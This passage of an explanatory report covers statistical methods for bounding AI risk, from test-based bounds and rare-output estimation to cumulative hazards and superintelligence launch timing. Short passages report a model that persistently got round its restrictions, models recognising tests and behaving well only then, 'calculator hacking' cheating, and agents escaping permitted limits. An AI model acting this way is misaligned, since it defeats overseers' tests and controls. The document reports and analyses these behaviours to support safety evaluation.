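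A good record with earlier projects adds little. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we start with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

If ten out of ten systems have met their targets, Laplace's rule of succession gives an 11/12 probability that the eleventh will too, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it misses. The rule also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones.

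Strong prior beliefs would reduce the testing needed, but someone has to justify them. When tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the exact prior, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns. Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this by requiring only a partial belief from engineers, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains.

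Suppose the grid engineers have confidence θ that the blackout risk is at most 0.1%, and they want to show that it is at most 1%. The worst prior puts weight θ at exactly 0.1% and the rest just above 1%. After n clean runs, the confidence that the risk is at most 1% is

θ × 0.999ⁿ ÷ [θ × 0.999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.99ⁿ]

| Confidence before testing that the risk is at most 0.1% | Clean runs needed to be 95% confident that it is at most 1% |
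|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

The saving comes almost entirely from the first column. In the last row, the engineers have assumed what they wanted to show. Without that stronger prior belief about 0.1%, the tests may not raise their confidence at all. If the engineers can say only that they are 80% confident the risk is at most 1%, the worst prior puts 80% of the weight at exactly 1% and 20% just above it. Clean runs provide no way to distinguish between these two values, so the confidence stays at 80% however long the tests continue.

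Nobody would hold the prior behind that extreme result, but the result shows when a conclusion depends on assumptions the engineers never stated.

For self-driving cars, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the failure-free miles needed to a feasible number. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions work that identifies cases where road testing can't demonstrate the desired reliability. It also describes an approach called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation accumulates. The early bound has to cover only a short period and few vehicles.

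### Lower bounds from a language model's output tree

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its possible answers to a prompt therefore form a tree, with a branch for each choice of token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path through the tree.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use this tree to calculate a bound without sampling error. Their program explores part of the tree, and a classifier labels each partial answer as harmful or harmless. Once an answer is harmful, every continuation also counts as harmful, as with the safety properties of Alpern and Schneider. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful branches gives

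sum over the harmful branches found ≤ true probability of a harmful answer

The program uses the model's internal activity to estimate which branches are worth exploring. If the estimates are poor, it finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is weaker, but still correct.

This is a sound lower bound, so it is never above the true probability. It can show that a model is at least this unsafe, but not that it is safe, because a lower bound of zero might mean either that the model is perfectly safe or that the search missed every failure. A regulator could therefore use it to reject a model whose lower bound exceeds the limit, but never to approve one.

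The experiments used single harmful requests to Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, with a budget of 1,000 tokens per test. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower bound was zero, and the upper end of its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval ranged from about 4% to 28%. The tree search found a positive lower bound in nearly every test. The highest was about 3 in 100 trillion for Phi-4 and 1.3 in a million for Llama, but the two figures can't be used to compare the models because the requests differed.

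For the Llama request with the highest lower bound, the two methods together put the probability of a harmful answer between 1.3 in a million and 10%. Nazeri and colleagues found harmful answers to one request and conclude from them that the model can't be certified as safe. That follows if safety means that such answers never occur. If safety instead means keeping their probability below a limit of 1 in 1,000, a lower bound of 1.3 in a million doesn't show whether the model exceeds that limit.

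The classifier is another weak point. In three of the four experiments it only looked for words on a short list, so it would count a refusal as harmful if it mentioned one of them. In those experiments, the bound is sound for the probability that the output contains a listed word, which isn't quite the probability of harm.

In principle, the tree could also give a sound upper bound, which would be 1 minus the total probability of the branches known to be harmless. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of up to 128 tokens, the tree has about 10⁶⁴⁰ complete branches. Checking enough of them to account for nearly all the probability is usually infeasible, even though a search can feasibly find a few bad ones.

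### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

Other researchers try to estimate the probability of rare behaviour as accurately as they can, without a guarantee. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the problem and tested several methods on tiny models with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a model would output a particular next token, which was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They used over 4 billion random samples to find the true probabilities, but allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

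Importance sampling was the most accurate method. It draws samples from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, then weights each sample to correct for the change. If an output has a probability of 1 in 10 under the new distribution and 1 in 100,000 under the original, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of an event. Wu and Hilton also extrapolated from patterns in the models' internal activity, which was less accurate but can give an estimate even when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour.

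In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from small tests to large deployments. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model would respond with the unwanted behaviour. On a suitable scale, the highest probability rises by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so they could extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

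Being within a factor of ten is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but an error that large could mean that a claimed risk of 1 in 1,000 is really 1 in 100. Across all the tests of worst-query risk, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

Several successors appeared in 2026. One of them, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), applies importance sampling to whole answers, drawing them from a deliberately less safe version of the model. The method matches estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

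Angell and colleagues also show that testing only one answer per request can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the tiny models of Wu and Hilton. Methods that search for triggering inputs often estimated zero for the rarest events, because they found no such inputs. An extrapolation method from the earlier paper tended to overestimate, while Parulekar and Liu's own method was closer on average but gave estimates that varied more. They recommend choosing a method according to which error would be worse. For a safety limit, overestimating the probability is usually better than underestimating it.

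The most realistic test comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed the final answer from each and had the new model write its own. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these answers to predict the rate after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

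Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The researchers predicted that a form of cheating called "calculator hacking" would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but it occurred 35.2 times. Multiplying the prediction by five as a safety margin would still have left it about four times too low. Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it did better on behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

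Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that didn't respond as they would in real use. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulated environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. None of the rate estimates is an upper bound, however, because the methods don't guarantee that the true rate isn't higher.

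### Why a good record may not carry over

A test bound applies to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. A difference between the conditions in testing and in use is called distribution shift.

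One conversion is possible if the company can limit the shift. If no situation is more than k times as likely in use as in the tests, then

P(failure in use) ≤ k × P(failure in tests)

Suppose the agent fails in every extreme heatwave and at no other time, and these heatwaves occur in 1 in 1,000 test runs. If a warmer climate makes them 100 times as common, the risk of failure rises from 0.1% to 10%. If the real grid can enter a state that never occurs in the tests, no finite k works, so the formula gives no bound.

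Shift can also be deliberate, because attackers search for inputs that work. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is 63%.

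An AI system may itself keep trying to get round its restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed these failures, and a probability bound based on short tasks would have been of little use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action.

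A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Suppose the grid agent always behaves well when it detects a simulation, and it detects 99% of them. Only about three of 300 clean runs then provide evidence about how it behaves on the real grid, so the 95% bound rises from 1% to about 63%. If the agent detects every simulation, the runs provide no evidence about its real behaviour, however many the company adds.

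Williams and colleagues list models' ability to recognise tests among the main weaknesses of ordinary safety evaluations. Their method reduces this problem by using real conversations, which the models classified as tests about as often as they did ordinary use. The method helps with chatbots, for which companies have millions of past conversations. It is harder to apply to rare emergencies, such as a grid failure, because a company may have no past cases to replay.

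### Tests alongside proofs

Dalrymple's original ARIA thesis requires a bound that holds for every plausible starting condition separately, which would avoid much of this trouble. A bound estimated from tests covers only the average risk across starting conditions. For example, an agent that always causes a blackout in 1 of 1,000 equally likely starting conditions, and never in the others, has an average risk of 0.1%, well within a 1% limit. But it fails the ARIA requirement, and an attacker who can choose the starting condition can cause a blackout every time.

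If the risk is at most 1% in every condition, the overall risk is also at most 1%, however often each condition occurs. A finite set of tests can't by itself establish that the risk is this low in every condition.

But tests, unlike proofs, can use the real system. A trial on the actual power line might reveal a corroded joint that is missing from the model. Tests can also expose harms that nobody thought to specify. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of their simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking, then a new behaviour, in GPT-5.1 before its release.

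OpenAI argues that because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, companies should combine testing with limited release, close monitoring and the ability to stop. This is sensible if early failures are small and reversible, but it doesn't suit harms that would be unacceptable even once.

Tests can also check a proof's assumptions. The barrier proof for the power line assumed that demand never moves the load by more than 3 points between commands. Suppose the company examines a million independent intervals and finds no larger change. By the rule of three, the chance of a larger change is at most 3 in a million per interval, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, the proof's assumption would be expected to fail about 11 times over the agent's ten years.

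## How small risks add up over time

Even a tiny risk adds up over the millions of commands that the grid agent issues. A "one in a million" risk of a blackout could be per command, per day or over the agent's whole life. If it is per command, a blackout is almost certain within ten years, whereas almost any regulator would accept that risk for the whole ten years. A risk figure therefore means little without its unit and its horizon, the period or number of uses that the safety goal covers.

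### From one command to ten years

Let p be the probability that a single command causes a large blackout. If the commands are independent, the chance that none of n commands does so is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one blackout is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a million and 3.65 million commands, the ten-year probability is about 97%. To keep it at 1 in 10,000, the company needs a p of about 3 in 100 billion, some 36,000 times lower.

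Each row of this table gives the same risk in four units:

| Over ten years | Per year | Per day | Per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 36.5 million | 1 in 36.5 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 363,000 | 1 in 363 million |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 5.3 million |

When the total risk is small, dividing it by the number of uses gives almost the right risk per use. This approximation fails for larger totals. For example, multiplying one in a million by 3.65 million gives 3.65, which is the expected number of blackouts and can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

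Stating the bound per command instead of per run doesn't make the evidence easier to collect. By the rule of three, a bound of about 3 in 100 billion per command requires about 110 billion commands without a failure. That is the same 30,000 ten-year runs needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 per run.

The formula also assumes that every command is equally risky. A hazard rate drops this assumption. It is the chance of the harm per unit of time or use, given that the harm hasn't happened yet, and it can change from month to month. If H is the sum of the hazards over the whole period, the probability of the harm is

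1 − e⁻ᴴ

This works because the chance of getting through every month is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…, which for small hazards is very close to e raised to minus their sum. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which concerns the loss of human control over AI, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year H is 0.12, and the probability is about 11%. (The paper counts the hazard of each month spent at a given level of AI capability separately from the hazard of each advance.)

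Hazards can be added, so it is easy to see where a risk comes from. Suppose the grid's hazard is 0.3% in each of three winter months and 0.05% in each of the other nine. H is then 1.35% a year, two thirds of it from winter, and the probability of a blackout within ten years is about 13%.

### Risks with no end date

Some safety goals have no time limit. Someone who wants AI never to cause human extinction presumably doesn't mean only in the next ten years. If the hazard stays constant at any level above zero, the cumulative hazard H grows without limit and the harm is certain to happen eventually. A hazard of 0.1% a year gives a probability of harm of about 63% over 1,000 years and 99.995% over 10,000.

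People have used this reasoning to argue that nuclear war is inevitable, because its probability in any given year is above zero. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the hazard can fall. If it is 1% in the first year and halves every year, the hazards add up to 2%, and the probability of the harm ever happening is only about 2%. The condition for having some chance of surviving forever is that the hazards have a finite sum:

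h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … < ∞

(No single hazard may be 100%, of course.)

*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) analyses how the eventual probability of war depends on changes in its yearly probability. If the yearly probability falls by a constant factor each year, the eventual probability is below 1 whatever the starting level. If the yearly probability doesn't fall, or if the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate, the eventual probability is 1. For example, a yearly probability of 1% that falls by a half, then by a quarter, then by an eighth, and so on, never drops below about 0.29%, and even a constant yearly probability of 0.29% makes war certain eventually.

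A hazard that falls towards zero can still make harm eventually certain if it falls too slowly. For example, if the hazard is 1% in year 1, 1/2% in year 2, 1/3% in year 3 and so on, the sum is infinite, so harm is certain to happen eventually. But the probability of harm would take about 10³⁰ years to reach 50%, so this may have no practical importance. A regulator should probably care more about the total risk over a few centuries than about the risk over unlimited time.

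A "forever" goal still demands much more than a low risk today. Suppose the total risk must stay below 1%. If the hazard halves every year, it can start at about 0.5%. If it falls by only 1% a year, it has to start at about 0.01%. In both cases, there must be good reason to believe that the improvement will continue indefinitely.

No test record can supply that reason. Even 10,000 years without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the average hazard was below about 0.03% a year, and a constant hazard at that level would still eventually lead to failure. A proof can cover unlimited time, as the barrier certificate for the power line does, but each year there is some chance that its assumptions about demand and equipment will stop holding. Dalrymple and colleagues add that we should assume conditions will shift over long periods, because powerful AI is itself likely to create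 unprecedented situations.

Another way to keep the total finite is to end the exposure. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models an AI agent that keeps attempting a task. Each attempt ends in approved completion, a safe stop or an escape from the agent's permitted limits, or else leads to another attempt. If the hazards are constant, then

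eventual probability of escape = escape hazard ÷ total hazard of ending

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of escape and a 9% chance of ending the process safely, and attempts continue until one of these happens. The probability of eventual escape is then 10%. Capping the number of attempts at six keeps it below 5%. Allowing more attempts never lowers the risk, so a risk limit implies a maximum number of attempts.

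The same formula applies to retiring the grid agent. If its blackout hazard is 0.1% a year and the company has a 10% chance each year of switching it off for good, the probability that it ever causes a blackout is about 1%. Retiring the agent helps only if its replacement is safer.

### When failures are linked

The 97% figure assumes that the commands fail independently. If the company knows only that each command has a one in a million chance of causing a blackout, the ten-year probability could be anywhere from one in a million to 100%. It would be one in a million if, for example, the only danger were a flaw that made every command cause a blackout, and the agent had a one in a million chance of having that flaw.

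The stricter target is more robust because it holds however the failures are related. The chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so at 1 in 36.5 billion per command, the chance of any failure in 3.65 million commands is at most 1 in 10,000. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring AI risk continually, uses the same arithmetic when it divides a total allowed failure probability equally among three components and all future steps.

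Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the world model by putting a lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the chance that a proof holds in reality. How useful this bound is also depends on how the errors are related. The bound is right if ε caps the chance of an error at each of the n steps, whatever has happened before. But a model that is wrong about the protective relays today will still be wrong about them tomorrow. If there is a 1% chance of that mistake and no other mistake is possible, the model has a 99% chance of being right for all ten years. Putting ε = 1% into the formula gives a lower bound of practically zero, which is correct but too low to be useful. It is better to treat persistent errors as a single risk for the whole period.

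Linked failures aren't always bad. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, give the example of two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time:

| Harm occurs when | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Either belief is wrong | 36% | 20% |
| Both beliefs are wrong | 4% | 20% |

If an error in either of two beliefs is enough to cause harm, the risk is lower when the beliefs tend to be wrong at the same time. But if the second belief is supposed to be a backup for the first, it gives no protection when both are wrong together.

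Suppose each of the company's forty regional agents has a 1% chance of causing a blackout. Bouke points out that the chance of at least one failure then lies between 1%, the risk for one agent, and 40%, the sum for all of them. The low end is still dangerous, because all forty regions then lose power together and no neighbour can help. On average, 0.4 agents fail in either case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar danger on a larger scale, since a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application built on it, across several sectors at once.

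Redundancy is especially vulnerable to failures with a shared cause. An agent and a backup that each fail 1 time in 1,000 have a one in a million chance of failing together only if their failures are independent. If a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause, such as a bad weather forecast that both rely on, the joint risk is about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. Reducing each component's other failures would barely lower that risk.

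In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers each write their own version of a missile-launch program, and found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran 48 programs, written with different models and in different programming languages, on a million test cases. At least two programs failed in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

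Redundancy still helped. A single program failed 387 times per million on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times, about a threefold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed less than once per million, so an engineer who multiplied the probabilities would have expected an improvement of several hundredfold.

Using different AI models doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, at least roughly double the rate expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. Beaumaster and Schrater found something similar among copies of one model that had to infer how a teammate behaves. Switching to a stronger model cut a single copy's error rate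 from 32% to 11%, but the chance that three copies all made the mistake fell only from 16% to 9%. If the stronger model's copies had made errors independently, that chance would have been 0.15%.

Measuring how often pairs of backups fail together isn't enough to tell how often they all fail together. Suppose two coins are tossed, and backup A fails if the first lands heads, B fails if the second does, and C fails if they match. Every pair is independent, but all three fail together a quarter of the time. If C instead fails when the coins differ, every pair is still independent, but all three never fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that this matters in practice. In tests of 67 models from 21 providers, the models all got the same 5.2% of maths problems wrong, more than twice the rate their pairwise correlations predicted. That figure is rough because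 it rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that engineers should directly measure how often all the backups fail together.

Attempts can also be linked because an agent keeps its progress from one attempt to the next. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four stages, where an AI failed all ten tests at each stage. If every failure sends the AI back to the start, this record supports a claim of at most a 1% chance that it completes the task within 169 attempts. If the AI keeps its progress, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

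### Does an AI agent's hazard fall during a task?

Long horizons would be less worrying if an AI agent's hazard fell as it kept working. The best evidence on whether it does comes from METR, which measures how AI agents' success rates depend on how long a task takes a human. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that METR's results roughly fit a constant hazard for each minute the task would take a human. An agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

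Under this model, an agent can do tasks with 99% reliability only if they are no longer than about 1/70 of its half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes, so it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 50 seconds or less.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis after seeing another researcher's analysis. This used a Weibull curve, in which the accumulated hazard grows as

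H = (t/s)ᵏ

where t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. But it would do worse on short tasks, and its 99% length would shrink from 1/70 of the half-life to less than 1/1,000. Another curve that fits the data about equally well gives a 99% length 20 times longer than the Weibull curve does, so Ord calls these figures "deeply uncertain".

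Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such curves can't show that hazards fall within a task. Suppose half the tasks have a hazard of 10% a minute and the other half 1%. The average hazard starts at 5.5%, but after an hour almost all the surviving runs are on the lower-hazard tasks, so the average drops to about 1% even though the hazard within each task never changed. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

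Running the same task several times helps to show whether failures come from hard tasks or bad luck. Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs found no evidence that the chance of failing at each point, given no failure so far, falls as a task goes on. For some leading models, the runs suggested that it rises. But this interpretation assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as the same work given as a separate one-hour task.

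Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments, using chains of simple calculations on two open models, and it failed every time. In one experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 of 800 did when the same task continued to step 48. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for much of the difference. It is therefore still unclear whether hazards rise or fall within realistic tasks. Zhao suggests recording at fixed checkpoints whether each run is still correct.

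All these studies measure failure to finish a task, not catastrophe. An agent may give up without doing any harm, or do serious damage while completing its task. A half-life measured in minutes of human work therefore can't be converted into a blackout hazard for the grid agent.

Zhao's statistical point still applies. If the rate of blackouts across many companies' grids falls, the reason may be that the worst agents failed early and their owners removed them. Each remaining agent could be exactly as dangerous as it was on its first day.

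## Minimising risk over a long horizon

A company that wants to minimise the risk of a blackout has to compare the total risk of each course of action, because the option with the lowest risk today may not have the lowest total. Suppose that with human operators running the grid, the chance of a blackout is 0.2% a year. Installing the agent carries a 1% chance of a blackout during the changeover and a 0.05% chance each year after that.

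| Horizon | Keep the operators | Install the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 10 years | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 100 years | 18% | 5.8% |

The operators are the safer choice over five years, but the agent is safer over ten. A third option is to test the agent for two more years, which cuts the changeover risk to 0.3%. The ten-year risk is then 1.1%, lower than for either of the other options. A minimisation goal therefore requires its author to choose a horizon, list the options and rank them, but not to decide whether 1.1% is safe.

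The changeover risk is a step risk, which comes from making a change. The yearly risk is a state risk, which comes from staying in a situation and builds up over time. Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and most models of when to build advanced AI now use it.

### Never acting, or acting at terrible odds

If the harm to be minimised is "a blackout that the agent causes", the company can reduce the risk to zero by never switching the agent on. This definition leaves out the blackouts that the agent would have prevented.

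McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, faces this problem with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in practically every field. He guesses that building it in 2022 would have carried a 50% chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each further year of safety research would lower that risk by about one percentage point. On those figures alone, the obvious strategy is to delay as long as possible.

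The answer can change if the goal also counts dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence could remove. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes hardly matter. Their combined risk is about 1 in 10,000 per century, so a year's delay adds about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk while lowering AI risk by about one percentage point. Future technologies such as synthetic biology could matter much more. In McAleese's model, delay reduces total risk only while each year of waiting adds less than about one percentage point of other risks.

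The goal of minimising risk, taken alone, can also favour a terrible gamble. Suppose a lab thinks its AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and expects a rival to launch one with a 31% chance if it holds back. To minimise the risk, the lab should launch. The rival may likewise believe that its own AI is slightly safer, and then both have a reason to hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hit every player, whoever caused it. Because the loss appears in every player's payoff, it cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, so even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe does not deter them.

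A risk limit of 1% would forbid both launches. But if only one lab obeys it, the world still faces the 31% risk from the rival's launch. A limit also doesn't reward labs for reducing risk below it.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Safety engineers often follow a rule between the two, reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law the rule goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapse underground. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if these burdens are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

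Suppose a large blackout would cost society $2 billion, and the grid company could make three upgrades in turn. (The figures are invented.)

| Upgrade | Ten-year risk | Cost | Expected saving | 1% limit | As low as reasonably practicable | Minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better sensors | 1% → 0.5% | $5 million | $10 million | Optional | Required | Required |
| A second control room | 0.5% → 0.4% | $3 million | $2 million | Optional | Required | Required |
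| Duplicate lines | 0.4% → 0.39% | $40 million | $0.2 million | Optional | Not required | Required |

The second control room costs more than it is expected to save, but not grossly more, so the company has to build it. The duplicate lines cost 200 times what they would save, so the company does not have to install them. The law sets no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so cases between these two are open to dispute.

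The rule determines how much effort to put into an activity, not whether the activity should happen. Regulators therefore usually combine it with an upper limit on risk. The rule also depends on the risk estimate, so Hansson's shipbuilder could leave out the lifeboats if the calculated probability of sinking were tiny.

### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

It is hard to find a cost that would count as disproportionate for reducing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom (2013) supposes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, or about 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives on average. This assumes that a future life counts as much as a present one, whether or not the person would otherwise exist.

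Bostrom concludes that people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should follow a rule he calls "maxipok":

choose the action with the highest P(OK outcome)

An outcome is OK if it avoids existential catastrophe. Aiming for an OK outcome therefore means minimising the risk of a broad category of harm. This category includes extinction and permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the technology it could have had. A ban on AI that froze technology forever could therefore count as a catastrophe, while a delay of fifty years would not. Counting permanent stagnation as a catastrophe partly fixes the problem that minimising risk can favour never acting.

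Maxipok, the rule of choosing the option with the highest probability of an OK outcome, sets no minimum for that probability. If the best available option has a 40% chance of an OK outcome, maxipok selects it. Bostrom prefers this to the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction always remains, so following maximin would mean planning as if extinction were coming and enjoying the present while we can.

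Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb, since preventing catastrophe isn't the only moral aim. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* gives a case where it goes wrong. A world government could cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but would lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice. But if a good future is worth 100, the world government yields 95 and the status quo yields 99 on average. Maxipok's strict threshold causes this error, as a strict threshold did in the example of blackouts affecting 990,000 people.

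### How long is it worth waiting?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom instead looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the longest expected lives, leaving out future generations. He likens superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine.

The simplest version compares launching now with never launching. People have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and Bostrom assumes they would have 1,400 if it went well, because it would keep death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

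(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% figure is the risk at which average life expectancy breaks even, which is far above the risk most people would accept. Averaging also gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom later accounts for risk aversion and differences between people. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while the young and healthy lose less by waiting.

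The next version lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1 in 40) before the launch and m₁ (1 in 1,400) after a successful one. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. Rearranging the formula shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), whatever the risk was at the start.

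Discounting, which means giving less weight to years further in the future, can change the answer a great deal. These are the delays when the risk starts at 50%:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to (no discounting) | Delay, no discounting | Delay, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

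In the first row, slow progress makes people accept a higher risk, since they would die of other causes while waiting. Discounting makes them more patient because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries. But if life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the best delay in the first row would fall from 29.1 years back to zero. With no safety progress at all, adding 3% discounting to the basic model changes the best choice from launching now to never launching.

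The choice of whose lives count matters at least as much. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) instead weighs the risk of launching against other existential risks that build up during the delay. Suppose those other risks are 0.1% a year and a successful launch would end them. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the total risk of catastrophe is lowest, at about 4.6%, after a delay of about 38 years, when the launch risk is just under 1%. Launching after 9.4 years, the optimal delay in Bostrom's model, would carry a total risk of about 19%.

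Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warns that it is rational for selfish actors to accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. A technique that lowers the risk to a level a selfish actor will accept may cause a launch that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

Bostrom had planned to analyse existential risk too, but the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says this may never get done. The paper does not recommend a policy, but it suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers can learn most when they have the actual system to study. In one version, they test the system each time their work has cut its risk by a fifth, and use the results to decide when to launch. This seems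 much better than choosing a date in advance, if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

A pause can also backfire. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen, including work moving to less careful countries, the pause becoming permanent, and a pause coming so early that people refuse another when they need it. Anyone who considers a pause as a way to minimise risk should therefore estimate the risk under the pause that would actually happen.

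### Learning when one mistake is fatal

The calculations so far assume that someone can estimate each option's risk in advance. An agent that learns while operating often can't, and most learning algorithms find out what works by trying every option. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor instead. For the grid agent, the mentor could be an experienced dispatcher who says which command to issue.

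At each step t, let μₜ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product

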